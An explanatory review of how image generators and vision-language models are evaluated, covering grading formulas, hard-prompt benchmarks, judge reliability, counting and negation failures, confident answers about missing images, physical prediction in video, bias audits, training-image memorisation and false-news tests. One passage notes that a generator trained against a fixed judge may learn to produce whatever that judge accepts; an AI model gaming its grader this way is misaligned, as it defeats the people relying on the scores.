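For automatic grading, Kamath and colleagues use a method called Soft-TIFA. The judge, a VLM called Qwen3-VL-8B, answers one question per atom, and the grader records how much probability it gives the correct answer. The average of these probabilities is the atom-level score, and their geometric mean is the prompt-level score:

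prompt-level score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the judge gives four of five atoms a probability of 0.99 and the last, plainly wrong one a probability of 0.01. The atom-level score is 0.79 and the prompt-level score is 0.39, while a person who requires every atom to be right would give the picture zero. With ten atoms and one plain mistake, the prompt-level score is 0.63. The formula therefore gives partial credit, and more for longer prompts. EPIC's 71% on GenEval 2 is a score of this kind, so it doesn't mean that 71% of the pictures satisfied the whole prompt.

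The table compares *EPIC*'s measurements of the small FLUX.2 model with pure multiplication. Overall, this model got about 79% of atoms right.

| Atoms in the prompt | If each is right 95% of the time | If each is right 79% of the time | Small FLUX.2 model, Soft-TIFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 31% | 39% |
| 7 | 70% | 19% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 17% |

The measured scores fall nearly as steeply as the third column predicts. Partial credit helps explain why they are higher throughout.

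Soft-TIFA ranks pictures well. Given one picture that people accepted and one that they rejected, it scores the accepted one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore with the same judge. VQAScore with GPT-4o as the judge reached 91.2%, so asking about each atom helped more than switching to a proprietary judge. Kamath and colleagues expect their method to drift less than others, but they don't guarantee it.

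When developers train a generator to raise its score from a fixed judge, the generator may learn to produce whatever that judge tends to accept. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes a training method for image generators and reports a second score from an unrelated vision-language model that answers the same questions. A gain under both judges is more convincing, though both may overlook the same mistakes.

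Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, argue that fixed lists of prompts slowly lose their value as generators improve, and explore using a VLM that interacts with the generator it is testing. *DynEval* (2026) also proposes a changing test, aimed at failures that existing graders miss or score inconsistently. The drawback of changing tests is that models tested at different times may not have faced the same prompts.

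### An exam of 801 hard prompts

*GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, looks for tasks that the best generators still can't do. Its 801 prompts average 199 words and cover nine abilities. They test things a grader can verify, such as whether a compass needle points toward the setting sun, rather than matters of taste.

The researchers wrote sample prompts and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, suggest about 1,600 similar tasks. Five image generators then attempted the tasks. The researchers dropped a task if three or more generators got full marks, and kept each remaining task only if its average score was low, usually below 35 out of 100, so low scores are by design.

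The selection also disadvantages those five generators, which include GPT-Image-2 (the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0) and Nano Banana 2. The researchers generated new images for the final test, which removes the effect of bad luck in the first round, but the tasks still disproportionately test things these five do badly. GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2, and its successor GPT-Image-2.5, which took no part in the selection, scored 14.9. Some of that gain may come from how the researchers chose the tasks.

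#### Grading a picture of 23 dice

One prompt specifies 23 dice that add up to 131. Since 23 dice can show at most 138, at least 16 of them must show a six. Sixteen sixes and seven fives would work. The total for 23 dice thrown at random averages about 80, so a generator that draws the right number of dice with a typical mix of faces will still miss the total by a wide margin.

The grader begins with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. A VLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers yes or no, and a single failure gives the picture a score of zero. If the picture passes, the grader draws a box around each die, and the judge checks whether the boxes fit. The grader redraws them until they fit or it runs out of attempts. It then writes a file that lists the number each die shows and the position and size of its box. A short Python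 script counts the dice and adds up the numbers. *GenOlympiad* calls this use of boxes and lines evidence grounding. It means the judge only has to inspect one die at a time.

Suppose the picture has 23 dice, fifteen showing six and eight showing five. The count is right, but the total is 130 instead of 131. The strict score is zero because the picture must pass every hard question. The relaxed score gives credit for the count, which would be 50 points if the two questions had equal weight. A picture with 21 sixes and one five would get the same scores, because it has the right total but only 22 dice.

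The grader's errors can compound too. If it read each die correctly 99% of the time, it would read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time, and misreading one die is enough to make it fail a correct picture.

#### Scores by ability

The table shows strict scores out of 100 for the two image generators with the highest relaxed scores, and for two ways of getting help from a language model.

| Ability | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code |
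|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the image | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Instructions against common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbols, such as circuits or sheet music | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Space and 3D | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
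| Hidden calculations, such as the dice | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Consistency across the image | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| All tasks | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

In *GenOlympiad*, Nano Banana Pro leads the image generators, although GPT-Image-2.5 does better on space and 3D. The scores of OpenAI's models rose with each release, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5, but the results don't include the newer Images 2.6. Among models that anyone can download, FLUX.2 dev scored 3.5, the same as its predecessor, FLUX.1 dev.

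The researchers ran GPT-Image-2.5 on the whole exam twice. It scored 14.9 and 14.2, and 702 of the 801 tasks got the same score both times. If every task had the same chance of success, about 14.5%, only three-quarters of the strict results would match. The model therefore seems able to do some tasks and not others, so retrying a failed task will help less than the average score suggests.

#### Rewritten prompts and drawing with code

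Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score, but the gain varied widely by ability. Its score on hidden calculations rose from 6.5 to 55.8, about as high as GPT-6 Astra's. A rewritten prompt can ask for sixteen sixes and seven fives, so the image generator no longer has to work out the sum. The low original score in this category therefore came mostly from the calculation rather than the drawing. The rewriter has to be good enough to solve the problem. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for rewriting prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

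With prompt rewriting, the strict score for space and 3D fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Rewriting may not have made the pictures worse, because the relaxed score barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3, and the strict score for symbols fell further by chance, from 20.5 to 13.5, between the two runs without rewriting. Still, neither score for space and 3D improved, and however detailed a prompt's description of three-point perspective is, the image generator still has to draw it.

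GPT-6 Astra scored highest without using an image generator, by writing a web page with JavaScript code that draws the picture. A loop can draw exactly 35 objects, whereas the image generators that researchers have looked inside seem to lack an exact counter. Even so, Astra passed only 40.8% of the tasks on quantity and precision, which suggests that many of these tasks require more than drawing the right number of objects.

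The code drawings also scored lower on visual appeal. On a ten-point scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Astra scored 4.61, Nano Banana Pro 5.08 and GPT-Image-2.5 5.51. The coding models had internet access, which gave them an advantage on prompts that depend on current facts, such as today's air quality. The researchers checked their grader against people only on pictures from image generators, so its accuracy on code drawings is unknown.

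### How well the judges judge

For that check, 41 people answered 365 of the benchmark's questions about randomly chosen pictures, with three people per question. The automatic judge's verdict matched the majority answer 95.3% of the time. On 117 hard questions that needed grounding, the judge's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time when it was given boxes and lines.

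*EPIC* gives indirect evidence for checking images with specialised tools. Its standard version finds and counts objects with a detector. When a VLM judged all the requirements directly instead, the score on GenEval 2 fell from 71.5% to 63.7%. The system also stopped after an average of 5.75 runs of the image model rather than 13.6, which suggests the VLM accepted incorrect pictures too readily.

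Nano Banana Pro and the judge in *GenOlympiad* both come from Google, so the judge could be biased toward that model's pictures. *GenOlympiad* repeated the 365 questions with two OpenAI models as judges, and every pair of judges agreed more than 96% of the time. This makes a strong bias toward Google's pictures unlikely, although the judges may still make the same mistakes.

When the grader disagreed with people, it was usually too strict. It rejected 13 of the 187 answers that people accepted (7%) and accepted 4 of the 178 that people rejected (2%). At a true success rate of 15%, these errors would nearly cancel, and the measured rate would be 16%. At a true rate of 97%, the measured rate would be 90%. The grader is accurate enough for today's low scores, but its scores would drift from human judgments once generators became good at the tasks, much as GenEval's did.

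When the grader can't place its boxes, for instance because objects overlap or are too small, *GenOlympiad* leaves the task out of that generator's average. This happens much more often with weak generators, and the failure rate has a correlation of −0.92 with the strict score. Some of the omitted pictures may be fine, but if most are bad, the weak generators' scores are too high and the gap between weak and strong generators is wider than the reported one.

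A higher automatic score doesn't guarantee a difference that people notice. On the 200 DrawBench prompts, *EPIC* raised the VQAScore of the small FLUX.2 model from 0.856 to 0.896. In a blind comparison of pictures made with and without EPIC, volunteers chose EPIC's as the better match to the prompt 54.1% of the time, with ties counted as half. The difference was not statistically significant.

### One model, four scores

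In August 2026, Abdoli and colleagues at the data company Perle published *GenOlympiad*, a test of four image generators on 48 hard prompts. Nano Banana Pro came first with 84.8 out of 100. *GenOlympiad* also cites Nano Banana Pro's result on MathGen, a test of mathematical images.

| Benchmark | Score of Nano Banana Pro | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Abdoli and colleagues | 84.8 | Partial credit, minus penalties |
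| MathGen | 53.7 | Share of pictures that pass |
| *GenOlympiad*, relaxed | 40.0 | Partial credit on the hard questions |
| *GenOlympiad*, strict | 23.9 | Every hard question right |

Partial credit accounts for some of the spread. In the test by Abdoli and colleagues, each requirement in a prompt carries a weight from 1 to 10, and each unwanted flaw carries a penalty:

score = (weights of the requirements met − penalties) / (total weight of the requirements) × 100

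One prompt described a mailbox shaped like a car. FLUX.2 drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels but got the colour, the address, the snow and other details right. The image earned 44 of 54 points and lost 17 for flaws such as garbled small text, for a score of (44 − 17) / 54, or 50 out of 100. Under a strict rule, it would have scored zero for missing the main subject.

But a large difference would remain even under an all-or-nothing rule. Nano Banana Pro missed an average of half a requirement per picture, so at least about half of its pictures must have met every requirement, ignoring any flaws it added. Even that minimum is about twice its strict score on GenOlympiad.

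Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of prompts. Abdoli and colleagues started with written descriptions of about 7,000 real photographs and had a language model pick those that looked most complex. These prompts are long and detailed, but they describe real scenes, such as a kitchen with four chairs and two stools. Nobody checked beforehand whether they were difficult for image generators. *GenOlympiad* kept only tasks on which generators had done badly, and its researchers note that the scores don't represent performance on easy prompts. GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2 on *GenOlympiad* but 74.6 under a strict scoring rule on GenExam, a test based on school and university subjects.

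Abdoli and colleagues also judged the pictures differently, using two models. GPT-5.4-Pro looked at each picture and wrote a separate list of criteria for it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which ones the picture met. This split keeps a model from applying its own criteria. But seeing the picture first may affect which criteria GPT-5.4-Pro writes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs to the same model family as the winning image generator. The researchers mention both risks and did not compare the verdicts with human judgments. The lists also varied more than intended. One prompt asked for starting blocks numbered 5 to 8 at a swimming pool. Nano Banana Pro lost 8 points for getting those numbers wrong, Ideogram 3.0 lost 9 and Hunyuan Image 3.0 lost 10.

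Each generator made only one picture for each of 48 prompts, so small differences in score mean little. Nano Banana Pro led FLUX.2 by 2.5 points. About one point of that lead came from the mailbox prompt, on which Nano Banana Pro scored 100 and FLUX.2 scored 50. Different pictures for two or three prompts could have reversed their order. The gap of about 17 points between these two and the other two generators is much harder to attribute to chance.

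Other benchmarks involve different compromises. T2I-CoReBench covers more generators, 38 in all. FineGRAIN focuses on diagnosing errors, which it sorts into 27 types, but Abdoli and colleagues point out that it tests openly available research models, not commercial products. According to *GenOlympiad*, *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) bases its prompts on the needs of designers in fields such as games and fashion. A designer choosing a product would learn more from these prompts than from a request for 23 dice, though a developer deciding what to fix next might prefer the dice request.

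## Tests of image reading and physical prediction

Answers about pictures can be easier to grade than pictures, which require judgment, because a grader may only need to compare two numbers. But a vision-language model can often answer correctly without using the picture. If it answers that a dog has four legs, it may have counted them or relied on what it learned about dogs in training. Researchers therefore alter the picture, remove it, or draw shapes for which prior knowledge is little help. Tests of video generators have a similar problem, since a video can look right even when the objects in it move at the wrong speed.

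### Objects that aren't in the picture

An object hallucination occurs when a model reports an object that isn't in the image. An early method looked for these errors in captions, but *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that its results depended on the wording of the instruction and favoured short captions. The paper introduced POPE, a test made up of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The other half are about absent objects, which researchers choose at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. If an image shows plates and forks but no knife, a question of the last kind might be about a knife, and a model that answers by association will wrongly say yes.

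The POPE test has 27,000 questions about 500 images from each of three collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). Always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 50%, so researchers also report the share of "yes" answers that are right. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still used POPE. But the test covers only whether an object is in the image, so a model could do well on it without being able to count the chairs in a room.

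### Lines, circles and grids

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude on drawings so simple that knowledge of the world would hardly help.

| Task | Images | Average accuracy of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines (none, one or two) | 1,800 | 57% |
| Decide whether two circles touch or overlap | about 700 | 87% |
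| Name the circled letter in a word | 1,248 | 79% |
| Count overlapping circles | 240 | 39% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 240 | 31% |
| Count squares nested inside each other | 120 | 75% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 264 | 47% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 180 | 49% |

The models averaged 58% overall, against 24% for random guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. Many errors disappeared when the researchers moved the shapes further apart. They also trained probes on the image encoders of two small open models. The probes solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoders had kept the necessary detail and the language models had failed to use it.

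The best recent models have nearly solved this test. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* lists scores of 98.6% for Seed2.0 Pro, 97.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 84.2% for GPT-5.2 and 77.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. ByteDance published these scores to promote its model. The test has also been public since 2024, and any developer can generate more lines and circles for training.

BabyVision, a newer test, has 388 questions about basic visual skills, on which adults score 94.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that the best early model score on counting three-dimensional blocks was 20.5%, while people scored 100%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on tracing lines through crossings, and most other models scored zero. Scores have risen since, but unevenly. ByteDance's *Seed2.1* reports overall scores of 73.7% for Seed2.1 Pro, 55.9% for GPT-5.5, 54.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro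 and 22.2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

### An extra stripe

Tests that use abstract shapes miss a common source of error, which is a model's prior knowledge of what things usually look like. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 1,392 images, most of which showed something familiar with one detail changed, such as a bird with three legs, a logo with an extra element, a flag missing a stripe or a chessboard missing a piece. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the test images, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the usual count. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%.

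Suppose a model is asked to count the stripes on an Adidas-style shoe that has four stripes instead of the brand's usual three. It gives each possible answer one score based on its knowledge of the brand and another based on the picture, adds the two, and converts the totals into probabilities with the exponential formula that CLIP uses for captions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Picture | Total for "three" | Total for "four" | Probability of "three" |
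|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shoe | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 99.99% |
| Four stripes | 6 + 1 = 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 95% |
| Four stripes, brand harder to recognise | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 27% |

In the second row, the picture supports "four" as strongly as it supported "three" in the first, but the model still outputs "three". A real network doesn't keep two separate sums, but several results fit this account. Removing the background, which makes the subject less familiar, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points. A probe could read the number of legs from the image encoders with 95% accuracy, so the encoders did contain information about the extra leg.

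Scores on the same test vary widely among models of 2026. In ByteDance's February table, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 21.4%, GPT-5.2 scores 28% and Gemini 3 Pro scores 50.6%. In an updated ByteDance table, GPT-5.4 scores 42.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 73.5% and the April version of Seed2.0 Lite scores 80.6%.

Results on new images are less encouraging. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models on counting questions with four possible answers. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered pictures the model chose the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma 4 31B.

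Models wrongly gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed (64% to 67% of pictures) than when one had been added (22% to 36%). Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the picture itself seems to trigger the usual answer. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off by default, while ByteDance's table lists high reasoning settings for several of the rival models. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two tests, but turning reasoning on for four of the open models added only 3.8 points on average. Training on public examples could also explain the high scores on the older test. *CounterCount* tested neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor any Seed model, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

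People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The 48-point gap between people and models therefore compares majority votes from people with single answers from models. In a survey by Vo and colleagues, people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on the earlier test.

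The effect also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93.2% on original pictures to 15.1% on altered ones, but its accuracy on industrial images rose from 72.6% to 85.1%.

### Negation

Image generators often draw the cat in "a room without a cat", and models that read images have trouble with negation too. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench to test models like CLIP on this. In one task, the model must retrieve pictures that contain one thing and lack another, such as a beach without people. In the other, it chooses between descriptions that differ only in what they affirm or deny.

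*NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on negated questions and found significant weaknesses. As models grew, accuracy first fell and then rose, so a test of only small and medium models would have suggested that size makes the problem worse.

### Answers without an image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage, as distinct from a hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail when describing an image it did receive.

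When asked repeatedly to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases much more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. Melanoma and heart attacks were among the common answers. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore be told they have skin cancer.

Mirages also distort benchmarks. Four models answered questions from six well-known tests without the images and kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Random guessing explains part of this result, since a model that normally gets 80% of four-option questions right would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, to isolate the questions that require it.

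| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

These models answered most of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly after failing all of them without the image, which is good evidence that they use the pictures. On MicroVQA they did about as well as random guessing among five options. But the filter exaggerates the drop in scores, because it also removes questions the models guessed correctly by luck and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which are harder than average. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

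#### Why training permits this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is the uncertainty about the answer, and the difference I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a type of yes-no question is "yes" 95% of the time and the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image then adds 0.29 bits per question to the loss, compared with 1 bit if the two answers were equally common. Training therefore only weakly favours using the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer about one.

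To supply such examples, they trained models on each question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field, and taught them to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray. These are also hard for people to label, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of the 140 they checked.

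The trained models sometimes refused to answer questions about valid images. For one model, the refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs. If 100 of 10,000 questions arrived with a missing or wrong image and the test's rates applied, training would prevent 27 to 85 mirages. At that one model's refusal rates, it would also cause about 350 to 2,500 needless refusals. In radiology, that tradeoff could be acceptable in the best case but hardly in the worst.

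### Continuing a filmed scene

A video generator can also rely on what usually happens. Its training rewards it for frames that resemble real ones, and a physical error may affect very few pixels. A ball 20 pixels across covers about 0.06% of a frame of 1,000 by 500 pixels, so drawing it in the wrong place adds little to the average error. Viewers miss such errors too. A ball dropped from 1.25 metres lands after about half a second. If it takes a full second in a generated video, gravity in that video is a quarter of its real strength, but the scene may still look natural.

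*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) measures physical prediction with a test called Physics-IQ. The test uses 66 scenes, such as falling dominoes and pouring liquids, each filmed twice from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the remaining five. A program then compares the result with the real video on where things moved, when they moved there, how much they moved, and how far the pixels differ. A generated ball that follows the right path too slowly would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Since two real takes of a scene are never identical, a model scores 100% if its video differs from the real one by as much as the two takes differ from each other.

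No model reached 30% in the original study. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10%, although its videos were the hardest for a vision-language model to tell from real ones, so looking realistic did not guarantee correct motion in these models. Later in 2025, Sand AI reported that its model MAGI-1 scored 56% when given the video and 30% when given one frame. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so part of a low score can reflect missing information. The measures also penalise a generator that moves the camera, even if the scene obeys the laws of physics.

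### Familiar motion and general laws

Tests on films of real scenes can't show what a model learned from, because nobody outside the company knows what was in its training data. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training video models from scratch on simulated balls that moved at a constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. With more data and larger models, predictions became very accurate for speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and scaling up didn't reduce them.

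The mistakes suggest that the models matched new cases to similar old ones. When training left out a middle range of speeds, the model tended to speed up or slow down a ball in that range until it resembled the training examples. A model trained on balls of one colour and squares of another would turn a ball into a square if the ball had the squares' colour. A model that had learned constant motion as a rule would have made neither mistake.

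Scaling did help when the researchers varied the combinations of objects. As the number of scene types in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10%. Web-scale training covers far more combinations, so few cases may be truly new to a commercial model. But the experiment used small models trained on a few kinds of motion, so it can't show whether broader training would lead models to learn general physical laws.

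Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a written instruction and found that it could attempt dozens of visual tasks for which, as far as they knew, it had no specific training. It outlined objects, completed symmetrical patterns and guided a marker through mazes. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. This is good evidence of a new ability but poor evidence of reliability, because if every maze were equally hard, Veo 3 would succeed on only about 14% of individual attempts.

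These findings are compatible. Everything needed to solve a maze is visible in the picture, and any path that avoids the walls will do. To continue a filmed collision, the model has to estimate masses and speeds, and only one outcome is correct. Success at mazes is therefore weak evidence that Veo 3 could predict where a rolling ball will be two seconds later. This limitation matters more when a robot's software relies on a video model to predict the effects of a movement.

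Models that answer questions about videos have an easier task than models that generate them, because they don't have to produce the motion. Even so, Seed2.0 Pro scored only 67.4% and Gemini 3 Pro only 58% on ContPhy, a test of physical reasoning, in ByteDance's February table. Gemini 3 Pro's score is 61.1% in the updated table, so repeating or changing the procedure can shift a score by three points. On TOMATO, a test of motion perception, Seed2.1 Pro scores 79.5% and people score 95.2%.

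### Drawing and describing

A person who deliberately draws a dog with five legs can also count them, but models don't reliably have both abilities. Vo and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw animals with extra legs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model from the same family, miscounted the legs in every picture. People had picked out the successful drawings, so the generator may have failed often as well. When asked for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four, so a bias toward the familiar affects drawing as well as counting.

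Two models from one family may share little of their training, so a fairer test checks whether one unified model can use the same piece of knowledge both to answer a question and to draw a picture. *GIR-Bench* (2025), which includes such a comparison, reported that unified models are better than generation-only systems at drawing pictures that require reasoning, but that a gap remains between what they understand and what they can draw. Evidently, a model that can use a fact to answer a question can't always use it to draw, even when one network does both.

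The gap also affects systems that check their own pictures. If a system correctly draws the four-eared rabbit a user requested but its checker counts two ears, the system will discard the picture and try again. At the average accuracy in *CounterCount*, a checker would wrongly reject about half of correct pictures like this one. It would be better at catching a rabbit mistakenly drawn with two ears, since the models counted correctly on 91.6% of normal pictures. A checker that relies on what rabbits usually look like therefore works worst on unusual requests, where the generator most needs a second try.

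## Audits, disclosures and incidents in deployed image systems

Once the public can use an image model, a picture can be a problem even when it matches its prompt, which a benchmark would count as a success. For example, someone might ask for a news photograph of an event that never happened. Other problems lie in details the prompt doesn't specify, such as whether "a doctor" is a man or a woman. Outside auditors choose their own test prompts but can't see what ordinary users request. Developers can see those requests, while journalists and campaigners mostly learn of incidents in which the images are public.

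### Who appears when the prompt doesn't specify

Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, prompted Stable Diffusion for faces of people in various occupations and compared the results with US employment statistics. The model exaggerated the white majority among software developers, who were about 56% white in the US but 99% white in the generated images. Guidance, which makes a model's images less varied, may contribute to this exaggeration.

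*Stable Bias* (Luccioni et al., 2023) measured race and gender bias in 96,000 images from DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, without anyone having to judge the race or gender of the fictional people in them. The researchers generated portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and grouped them by visual similarity. They then checked which groups the pictures of 146 professions most resembled. All three models underrepresented marginalised groups, and DALL-E 2 did so the most. For prompts such as "CEO" and "director", it generated white men 97% of the time.

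The most detailed figures on GPT-4o's image generator come from its developer, OpenAI. The company generated 20 images for each prompt, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and used software to label the people in them.

| Pictures of one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 86% | 79% |
| Share of white people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
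| Prompts that gave more than one racial category in 20 images | 52% | 85% |

The third row is more informative than the first. If GPT-4o had drawn a man 79% of the time regardless of the prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts would have produced 20 people of the same gender, but 54% did. The model must therefore have drawn men almost every time for some descriptions and women almost every time for others, which the 79% average doesn't show.

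Journalists have found similar patterns in other recent systems. For *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), Wired reviewed hundreds of clips from OpenAI's video generator and found that the pilots and chief executives were men, while the flight attendants and receptionists were women. In December 2025 the Guardian gave Nano Banana Pro the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" dozens of times. All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children. Tests like these can establish that stereotypes exist, but not how common they are across all requests, because reporters choose prompts where they expect stereotypes.

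There is also no agreed target. A model could match the workforce of one country, show all groups equally often, or vary its choices as widely as possible. OpenAI reported the figures for GPT-4o without claiming that any balance is correct. Its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no bias figures, so they don't show whether the progress from DALL-E 3 to GPT-4o continued.

### Training images that models reproduce

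If a captioned photograph appears hundreds of times in the training data, a diffusion model can lower its loss by learning to reproduce that photograph. This is called memorisation, and it raises questions about copyright and privacy, since many training pictures show real people.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion reproduces images from its training data. They picked the 350,000 most frequently duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total. Pictures made from different random seeds should differ, so they used a program to find captions for which many of the 500 were nearly identical, then compared those pictures with the original image. The model had reproduced 94 training images almost unchanged by a strict numerical criterion, and inspection by hand raised the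 count to 109.

The researchers recovered about 0.03% of the images they tried to extract from Stable Diffusion, and they had chosen the images most likely to be reproduced. An ordinary prompt would reproduce a training image much less often. However, the study doesn't cover everything the model had memorised, because it tested only heavily duplicated images, using only their original captions. Images can also be memorised without being duplicated, since the researchers recovered 3 of 500 unusual images that each appeared just once in the training data of Google's Imagen. The same method recovered none from Stable Diffusion.

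Removing duplicates from the training data only partly prevents a model from reproducing training images. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found what he called template verbatims, in which a model reproduces most of a training image but varies one part, such as the colour of a product. A search for exact copies can miss these. Webster found them even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates, and also recovered training images from Midjourney, a commercial generator.

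Marcus and Southen (2024) tested commercial systems without access to the training data. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, they showed Midjourney pictures that closely resembled frames from well-known films, sometimes after short prompts that didn't name the film. People easily recognise famous films but would probably miss a copy of an unknown photographer's work, so audits of closed systems mostly find copies of famous works. Without the training images behind ChatGPT or Gemini, an auditor can't use Carlini and colleagues' method to measure how often those systems copy them.

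Courts have begun to consider the legal consequences of memorisation. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model doesn't store them. The ruling concerned the model's parameters, and whether a user infringes copyright by publishing a near-copy of a photograph is a separate question.

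### Pictures for false news stories

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests how readily generators illustrate claims it has already found to be false. In October 2025 it reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of 20 such claims. In December it reported that Nano Banana Pro produced images for all 30 false claims in its test, on subjects such as politics and public health.

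A score of 30 out of 30 is a clear result despite the small sample. If the true rate were below 90%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time, assuming that the claims are typical of false news stories. However, NewsGuard writes the prompts itself, and the test doesn't show how often real users make such requests or whether anyone believes the pictures. A generator with no filter would score 100% if it followed prompts well. The test therefore measures how rarely a system refuses, and a generator that gets better at following prompts will look worse on it unless the developer also improves the filters.

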